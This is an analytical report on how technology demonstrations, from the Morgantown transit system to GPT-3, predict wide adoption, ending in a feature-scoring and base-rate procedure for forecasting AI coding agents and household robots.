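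The transit system at Morgantown, West Virginia, had nearly every feature that RAND associated with failure. Its small driverless vehicles ran on a fixed track between parts of a university, and passengers could call one on demand. The federal transit agency began the project in 1970 and developed it on the campus instead of at a test track. The US Department of Energy task force reports that politicians wanted the system running within three and a half years, in time for the next presidential election. The cost rose to more than $60 million, and engineers cut the system back to save money. The project therefore produced little information about how closely the vehicles could follow each other or how many people would choose them over a car.

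By 1978 the Morgantown vehicles were running reliably and passengers reportedly liked them. But a campus has little in common with a city, so planners elsewhere would have learned little from the project even without the technical trouble. By contrast, a more successful project near Washington, D.C., gave ordinary buses their own lanes on the Shirley Highway and counted how many commuters switched to them. Other cities with similar commuter routes copied the idea.

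The refuse truck in Scottsdale, Arizona, is the most instructive of the three cases because almost everything went right. In 1969 the city tried a truck with a hydraulic arm that lifted and emptied bins, so nobody had to leave the cab. The city paid nearly 40% of the cost, the truck saved labour, and more than 90% of residents approved. But city staff had designed the mechanism without involving a company that equipped refuse trucks, and the RAND researchers reported that no company would then sell it. Other cities adopted it only piecemeal, although the energy task force called it a partial success and included it among the seven projects that spread.

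Rogoff (2015), in *Solid Waste Collection Automation in the United States*, says instead that truck makers such as Lodal and Maxxon worked with Scottsdale and other western cities to develop the equipment. Perhaps these companies joined after RAND had finished its interviews.

Automated collection did eventually spread, reaching hundreds of communities by the mid-1990s, according to Waste360's *In this tale of two cities* (1996). Trailer/Body Builders' *The move to automated refuse collection* (2005) estimated that 17.5% of American hauliers had at least one piece of automated equipment, which is not the share of collections that were automated. RAND had judged the truck only seven years after it appeared. Some of the 17 projects that had not spread significantly by the time of the study may also have been spreading slowly rather than failing, so the study is better evidence about which technologies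 spread quickly than about which ones ever spread.

### Does the pattern hold in other studies?

The energy task force sorted 13 of RAND's projects by how much risk the adopter faced in the market.

| What the technology changed | Projects | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| How something is made, with the product unchanged | 5 | 4 |
| How something is made, and the product | 2 | 1 |
| Costs, but only with mass production | 2 | 0 |
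| A new product or service | 4 | 2 |

A power company that installs a reactor still sells the same electricity, so it doesn't need to find new customers. This may explain why the first group did so well. The task force considered new products the riskiest, yet two of the four spread, including a hydraulic knee for amputees. The groups are too small to rank. Seven of the 13 projects succeeded, as many as RAND found among all 24, so the success rates in the table are too high for demonstrations in general. The task force thought the government could take credit for at most three of the seven.

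*The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support* (Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus, 2018) covers a much larger collection, with 511 demonstrations in nine areas, including wind, nuclear power, steel and carbon capture. It records each project's date, purpose, size and share of public money. The "valley of death" in the title is the stage between research and sales, where companies hesitate to invest because projects are expensive and risky and rivals can learn from the results. The "pork barrel" is the tendency of governments to keep funding bad projects.

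*Public support for low-carbon demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023) summarises the 511 projects. Technologies usually reached commercial size through many demonstrations, each larger than the last, so that engineers could learn from one before building the next. The share of public money varied widely, even within one technology. A fall in the price of a competing fuel could end a project that had no technical fault. The data describe how demonstrations proceeded and do not test RAND's 90% finding. They are still a reason to ask where a demonstration falls in such a series, because the first small plant is usually several plants away from a commercial one.

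Building a larger demonstration also adds risk. Nemet quotes a follow-up study of carbon capture in which each additional million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk that a project would stop by nearly 50%. Hart's *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* similarly warns against scaling up unproven technology too fast, based on 53 American energy demonstrations that began between 2009 and 2011.

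Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* that energy technologies made in small, cheap, repeatable units, such as solar panels, generally spread faster than those made in large units. Their costs also fell faster with experience. A manufacturer of small units gets thousands of chances to improve the product in the time it takes to build one power station. Bento and Wilson had earlier found no overall relation between a technology's unit size and the length of its slow first years on the market, so the advantage may appear mainly after the design has settled.

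In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) also considered how complex a design is and how much engineers must adapt it to each customer or site. They argued that simple, standard products get cheaper fastest, and that complex plants built to suit each site get cheaper slowest. Customisation was extreme in the schools in the Office of Technology Assessment study. Teachers preferred to write their own material even when good material from elsewhere was available, and only 5% of a sample of federally supported local projects became permanent.

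### Scoring the landmark demonstrations

These studies suggest six features to look for in the 24 landmark demonstrations (the match with RAND's 24 projects is a coincidence). Each feature gets a "yes" if people at the time could have seen that the answer was favourable, given the market they expected.

| Feature | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Small gap | cost, speed, scale and reliability were within roughly ten times what regular use needed |
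| Cheap failure | a user could correct or repeat a failed attempt at little cost |
| Suppliers and buyers | companies already made the main equipment, and customers already paid for the job |
| Easy to copy | another user needed only a copy of the software or another small, identical unit |
| Committed payer | whoever paid meant to use or sell the result |
| Right task | the demonstrated task was of the kind users wanted done |

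The next table gives the scores, with a dash for "no". Its last column shows whether wide use followed within ten years.

| Demonstration | Small gap | Cheap failure | Suppliers and buyers | Easy to copy | Committed payer | Right task | Total | Wide use in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 | yes |
| AlexNet | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | 5 | yes |
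| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | 5 | yes |
| Falcon 9 landing | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 5 | yes |
| Olympiad gold-medal scores | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | 5 | yes |
| CheXNet | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes | 4 | yes |
| Georgetown-IBM translation | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | 4 | no |
| Bell solar cell | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | 4 | no |
| Wright brothers' public flights | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 | no |
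| Heart transplant | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes | 3 | no |
| Concorde | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | 3 | no |
| Long automated drives | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | 3 | no |
| Urban Challenge | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | 3 | no |
| Towel-folding robot | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | 3 | no |
| Cultured-meat burger | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | 3 | no |
| Engelbart's computer | – | yes | – | – | – | yes | 2 | no |
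| IBM logo in atoms | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | 2 | no |
| Deep Blue | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | 2 | no |
| Watson | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | 2 | no |
| DARPA Robotics Challenge | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | 2 | no |
| AlphaGo | – | – | yes | – | – | – | 1 | no |
| Apollo 11 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| JET fusion record | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | no |
| NIF fusion shot | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | too early |

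Many of these scores are open to dispute. GPT-3 gets a "yes" for its performance gap because people could barely tell its short articles from human ones, but its output also included made-up facts. Nobody outside SpaceX knew what it would cost to refly the landed booster. In July 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that a system good at contest problems would help with research. Concorde gets a "yes" because the prototype was a full-size airliner and its running costs were a few times too high, not hundreds of times.

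The cross-tabulation leaves out the NIF shot, which is only four years old, and so covers 23 cases.

| Feature | Wide use within 10 years, with the feature | Without it | First service within 10 years, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 6 of 7 | 0 of 16 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 16 |
| Cheap failure | 5 of 12 | 1 of 11 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 11 |
| Suppliers and buyers | 6 of 15 | 0 of 8 | 12 of 15 | 4 of 8 |
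| Easy to copy | 5 of 12 | 1 of 11 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 11 |
| Committed payer | 3 of 8 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 15 |
| Right task | 5 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 7 |

The performance gap separates the cases best. Every demonstration that led to wide use within ten years had a small gap, and Concorde was the only one with a small gap that did not. If GPT-3, Falcon 9 and the olympiad systems were all rescored as not having a small gap, three of the four demonstrations with a small gap would have led to wide use, compared with three of the 19 without one. That difference is still larger than for any other feature. RAND's result for technical uncertainty, which comes from different projects in different decades, also supports this.

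Suppliers and buyers come second, and they seem necessary for fast adoption but far from sufficient. None of the eight demonstrations without them led to wide use within ten years, but neither did most of those that had them. Three of the eight without them (aeroplanes, solar cells and Engelbart's kind of computer) did come into wide use after 23 to 72 years, because somebody first had to build an industry.

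All eight demonstrations with a committed payer reached first service within ten years, but having one made little difference to wide use. This is to be expected, since an organisation that wants a product can put it into service by itself but can't make a whole market buy it. Demonstrations that were easier to copy tended to reach wide use faster, but ease of copying made no difference to first service, which may need only one working machine.

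Demonstrating the right task was often not enough for a technology to spread. Sixteen of the 23 demonstrations addressed a problem that people wanted solved, including those by the heart surgeons and the builders of the towel robot, but 11 of those 16 were not in wide use ten years later.

### Fission and solar cells

Nuclear fission looks like an exception to several of these findings. Reactors are large and complex, and governments paid for most of the early work, yet nuclear power supplied a tenth of the world's electricity by the early 1980s. Solar cells, which are small, identical and easy to copy, took 72 years to reach the same share.

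Fission had buyers that the other large state projects lacked. Power companies already bought steam turbines and sold electricity, so a reactor only had to replace the boiler. The companies also invested their own money. The US Department of Energy task force thought the owners of Connecticut Yankee, one of the two nuclear power stations in RAND's sample, would probably have built it without a subsidy because the expected savings were so large. By then engineers had run reactors for years, mostly for military customers. Large size and public money did less harm here because the technology was well understood and the users wanted it.

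Even so, more demonstrations alone would not have been enough. Power companies could not buy insurance against a nuclear accident until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the damages that victims could claim. The nuclear merchant ship Savannah, which Congress authorised in 1956, shows that government funding did not always lead to wider use of reactors. The task force notes that people often cite the ship as a case in which an agency's reputation suffered because the public mistook an experiment for a commercial product.

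Solar cells had a very large gap in cost. Small units get cheaper with experience, but the arithmetic is slow when the starting price is far too high. If cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles, the number of doublings *d* needed to cut it by a factor *F* is

*d* = ln(*F*) / −ln(0.8)

A tenfold price cut takes about ten doublings of production, or roughly a thousandfold increase. A thousandfold cut, from the $286 a watt of the 1950s to about 29 cents, takes 31 doublings, or a two-billionfold increase. Somebody has to keep buying at each price along the way. Satellite operators were the first buyers, but they needed few cells, so the early doublings added very little to the world's electricity. A small, repeatable unit makes a performance gap easier to close, but a forecaster still has to ask how wide the gap is.

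### Can anyone see demand in advance?

Baer and colleagues concluded that the spread of a technology depends on "market pull" rather than "technology push". This is arguably almost circular, because we judge whether there was demand for a product by whether people bought it. The rule therefore fits any outcome and can't be used to predict which technologies will spread.

The Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier of its kind, supports the objection. Two consultants surveyed the market before its launch and predicted it would fail because of its size and cost. According to the US Department of Energy task force, they did not foresee that fast, dry copies would lead people to copy far more, or that offices would rent a machine they would never have bought. The task force also cites a study of several hundred successful innovations, three-quarters of which began as a response to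 a clear need. But the study covered only successes, so it does not show whether innovations that begin with a clear need are more likely to succeed.

The objection is weaker against signs of demand that people can check beforehand. One is whether anyone already pays for the same job, and how much of the bill the new technology could save. In 1969 the US housing department launched Operation Breakthrough to make homes cheaper by building them in factories. Richard O'Neill, a magazine editor, had pointed out that the programme mainly aimed to reduce the cost of a house's shell. Even a free shell would have cut the price of the house by only 10–12%, since much of the rest went on land and interest. People dismissed O'Neill as reactionary, and the programme did little to cut costs.

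The same kind of arithmetic applies to Dial-a-Ride, a minibus service in Haddonfield, New Jersey, that picked people up at home. Similar services that paid bus drivers' wages cost as much as $15 an hour for each vehicle, so with five passengers an hour they needed a $3 fare to cover their costs. A service in Davenport, Iowa, that used taxis and taxi drivers needed only about $1. A study had recommended the taxi approach to the federal transit agency, but the agency rejected it.

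Another sign is whether future users will pay part of the cost. RAND's researchers suggested asking them before a demonstration begins, as a kind of market test. The test works only if the users are free to refuse. Hart found that the private share of the cost of American energy projects clustered around arbitrary levels that Congress had set, so that share is weak evidence of enthusiasm. Local governments often contribute office space and staff time instead of money, and they may do so just to obtain a grant.

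Neither sign would have predicted the photocopier's success. Looking for existing buyers will always undervalue products that create their own market, as it does for Engelbart's computer in the table above. The scores therefore measure how soon a technology might spread through an existing market, and are a poor guide to its eventual importance.

### Why the features need testing on new cases

The performance gap fits the landmark cases suspiciously well. All six fast successes are among the seven cases with a small gap, which would have a chance of about 1 in 14,000 if the successes had fallen at random among the 23 cases. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the fit, but hindsight bias could well explain it, because once we know a technology was in use two years later, it is easy to decide that it must have been nearly ready. A threshold of roughly ten times is imprecise enough for that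 bias to affect which gaps are counted as small.

The successes are also too alike. Five of the six are deep-learning programs, so the features may partly describe software. Counting deep learning once, as AlexNet, leaves only three demonstrations with a small gap, and two of those led to wide use within ten years.

The Scottsdale refuse truck, the first test case from outside the landmark set, had five of the six features. It worked at full scale and saved money, a missed bin did almost no harm, each truck was a copy of the last, the city wanted to use it, and collecting refuse was the right task. It lacked only a supplier. All five landmark demonstrations with at least five features led to wide use within ten years, but nine years after the Scottsdale truck appeared, only scattered cities had adopted such trucks. This is evidence against predicting spread by counting features, and for treating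 suppliers and buyers as a separate requirement.

A proper test would record scores for new demonstrations within weeks, before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose 60% of demonstrations with a small gap lead to wide use within ten years, compared with 20% of the others. Researchers would need about 23 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would then have to wait ten years. A faster method is to find forgotten demonstrations in old newspapers, give only the original reports to people who don't know what happened next, and compare their scores with the outcomes. Obscure cases like RAND's would suit this better than Apollo or AlphaGo, because nearly everyone knows the outcomes of those two.

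## How should a new AI demonstration change a forecast?

A forecaster can score a new demonstration on the six features and use the score to adjust a base rate. A strong demonstration might raise a 40% chance of wide use to between 54% and 67%. The choice of base rate often matters more than this adjustment, and researchers disagree about which one to use for AI. Some expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, while others expect it to remove the obstacles that slowed those technologies.

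### Do past lags apply to AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion, as *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, is the change in working methods, organisations, laws and norms that supports this use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the others.

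Safety is one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor studied hospital programs that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to the British magazine Prospect, these programs often failed in real use. Organisations are another limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that earlier technology has already sped up many of the steps AI can do, and that regulation or other outside constraints often hold back the slow steps that remain. A better model would not remove those constraints.

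Narayanan and Kapoor accept the usual argument that AI can reach people faster than earlier technologies because software costs almost nothing to copy, but they distinguish access from use. A factory owner had to buy and install every electric motor, while OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of existing users a new model overnight. Yet almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

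Later events support the other side. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which could decide for itself when to reason. Within days, Sam Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Those users probably hadn't learned anything new, since they no longer had to turn reasoning on themselves.

The two sides are also partly discussing different milestones. Wide use, which requires only that a tenth of a market uses the technology, is closest to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades applies mainly to later changes in how organisations work. A forecaster can accept their argument and still expect a particular AI product to come into wide use within three years, as chatbots did.

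### Could AI do the adapting itself?

A more radical objection is that AI will soon be able to do the slow work of adaptation. The podcaster Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

The argument starts from AI's progress in mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by autumn 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel accepts that AI has been better at solving well-defined problems than at finding new fields of mathematics, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Laboratories mainly want methods for training better models, and they can test each method by experiment. An AI that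 kept combining known ideas could therefore help build a better successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

If Patel is right, the same systems could rewrite a company's software, train its staff and prepare safety evidence for a regulator, which would shorten the lag between demonstration and deployment. The lag would shrink least where the delay is physical, as in clinical trials, where researchers still have to wait to see whether patients recover.

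Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's research. The main estimate, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measures how fast models improve, not how fast hospitals or factories start using them.

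*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop in which AI uses a fixed stock of computers and data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, put the chance of such a feedback loop above 50%.

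Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology framework applies "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely a discontinuity is. It is also about whether one would be enough to speed up deployment suddenly, since Narayanan also thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will.

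*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early impacts don't show that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies. This is a fair objection to treating past lags between demonstration and deployment as a law, but it doesn't provide other lags to use. A forecaster therefore still has to start from past cases and then allow some chance that they don't apply.

### How much are people using AI at work?

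Surveys from 2024 and 2025 found that many people used AI, but only for a small part of their work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, quotes the figures they relied on. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In follow-up surveys, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that in August 2025 about 55% of adults used it and workers spent 5.7% of their hours using it. It saved 1.6% of all work hours, or about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week when averaged over all workers.

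Companies adopted AI more slowly than individuals did. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, and the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours.

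Most of these savings are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Broad survey questions about AI use can also mislead. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

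All of this evidence predates 2026, when agents became able to do a day's programming, so it is a poor guide to what those agents can save. The most detailed recent figures are OpenAI's estimates of how often its own agents succeed at research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months for both lengths of task, but OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Such a change could greatly affect the average, because agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, for example,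 and monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the tasks, average success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

Other measures also suggest AI laboratories have changed quickly. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best agents.

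These companies are about the most favourable adopters possible, because their staff build the tools, can test much of the output automatically and don't need a regulator's permission to use it. Their use of agents doesn't count as first service, since they made the systems. It is better evidence of what agents can do in a willing organisation than of how soon a bank or a hospital will be as willing.

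### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the milestone, the market and a date.
2. Look up how often comparable technologies reached that milestone in the same time, and try at least two reference classes.
3. Score the six features from what is public on the day: a small performance gap, cheap failure, existing suppliers and buyers, ease of copying, a committed payer and the right task.
4. Decide how much likelier these scores are for a demonstration that will reach the milestone than for one that won't, and adjust the base rate by that ratio.
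5. Write down which new facts would change the estimate, and by how much.

The fourth step is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 40% base rate is 0.4/0.6, or odds of 2 to 3. If the scores are three times as likely with success as with failure, the odds triple to 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

A probability of 67% is too confident, because the features and their thresholds came from the same cases that seem to support them. One remedy is to halve the weight of the evidence by multiplying the odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, instead of by 3, since two such multiplications equal one multiplication by 3. The odds become 2/3 × 1.73, or about 1.15 to 1, which is a probability of 54%. Halving is only a convention, since nobody has measured how large the discount should be.

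Forecasters should use one ratio for all six features rather than multiply a separate ratio for each. Several of the features tend to occur together, especially in software, so multiplying would count the same advantage more than once. With ratios calculated from the landmark cases, a demonstration with all six features would get a combined ratio of about 290, which would raise a 26% chance of wide use to 99%.

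### Two worked forecasts

The table applies the procedure to a software agent that finishes a day-long coding task and to a robot that does housework. The ratios are judgements.

| Step | Day-long coding | Housework |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | agents finish a tenth of such tasks unaided, outside the companies that develop the models | a tenth of American households have a robot that folds laundry and tidies |
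| Deadline | end of 2029 | end of 2036 |
| Base rate | 40% | 10% |
| Features present | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Ratio | 3 | 1/3 |
| Estimate at full weight | 67% | 4% |
| Estimate at half weight | 54% | 6% |

Programmers already pay for coding agents, so wide use is the more useful milestone to forecast. METR's time horizons passed a working day in early 2026, so the end of 2029 is nearly four years after the demonstration. The landmark set has seven demonstrations of AI software since 2010, and three of them (GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and the olympiad systems), or roughly 40%, reached wide use within four years.

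A coding agent has all six features if the task comes from ordinary work. Its success rate is well within a factor of ten of what an employer needs, and a programmer can usually discard bad code, although a hidden security flaw can be expensive. The ratio of 3 is close to the ratio of 4 implied by the seven software cases. All three fast cases had at least five features, as did one of the other four, AlexNet, so the comparison is 100% against 25%. But a ratio from seven cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

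The forecaster can then add evidence from outside the landmark set. If the rapid change at OpenAI and Anthropic is twice as likely in a world where other companies follow by 2029 as in one where they don't, the odds that they follow double from 1.15 to 2.3, and the probability rises from 54% to 70%.

The reference class matters more than any of these adjustments. Only three or four of the full 24 demonstrations, about 15%, reached wide use within four years, depending on how early one dates the reuse of rockets. Applying the same adjustments to that rate gives 38% instead of 70%. The software class is the better match, because agents reach people through computers and subscriptions that customers already have. But some of its seven demonstrations are in the set because they spread quickly, so 70% is probably somewhat too high.

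Both the agents' success rate and how often people use them are worth watching. At OpenAI's 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, programmers would have to delegate about 29% of these tasks for agents to finish a tenth of them. If the success rate doubled, they would have to delegate only about 14%. A forecaster could decide now to halve the odds if an independent survey at the end of 2027 finds that agents finish under 2% of these tasks outside the AI companies, and to double the odds if it finds that they finish more than 5%. Those changes would lower the estimate to 54% or raise it to 82%.

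The definition for the housework robot has to exclude robot vacuum cleaners, which many households already own. None of the four robot and driving demonstrations from 1995 to 2015 led to wide use within ten years, compared with 26% of all 24 cases. A base rate of 10% lies between 0% and 26%.

The robot does well on four features. People already pay for housework, manufacturers already sell humanoid robots, every unit is a copy, and the companies paying for the demonstrations want to sell the result. But the performance gap is still large, and at least one home robot does its chores under remote control. Some failures could also cause injury, since a robot carrying a pan could drop it on a child. Only demonstrations with a small gap led to wide use within ten years, so the evidence counts against success. Giving it full weight lowers the estimate from the base rate of 10% to 4%, and giving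 it half weight lowers the estimate to 6%.

Manufacturing is another limit. A tenth of American households is about 13 million. If shipments of humanoid robots doubled every year from 13,000 worldwide in 2025, makers would have shipped about 53 million by the end of 2036, and a quarter of them would have to be working in American homes to reach that number.

First service needs a separate forecast because it should come much sooner than widespread deployment. Among the 24 demonstrations, 29% reached first service within five years in the market people had forecast, and 56% did so within ten. Home robots are already on sale to early adopters, so there is probably a better than 29% chance that ordinary households will regularly use one without a remote operator by 2031.

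The 6% estimate depends heavily on the chance of an intelligence explosion. Patel attributes to Erdil a 20% chance of one before 2029. If, for illustration, an explosion had a 50% chance of putting robots in a tenth of American homes by 2036, the estimate would become 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6%, or about 15%. With a 50% chance of an explosion, which is closer to Kokotajlo's view, it would be 28%. The coding forecast is less sensitive. Even if an explosion made wide use almost certain, a 20% chance of one would raise that forecast only from 70% to about 76%.

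A test of the housework forecast may come soon, as Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If that happens, speed will no longer be part of the performance gap, and the next things to check are the robot's price and how many hours it works in an unfamiliar home before someone has to help it. If independent tests show that both are within a factor of ten of what a household would accept, the forecaster should score the gap as small and redo the calculation. Another video of a robot folding a shirt in its maker's laboratory should hardly change the estimate.
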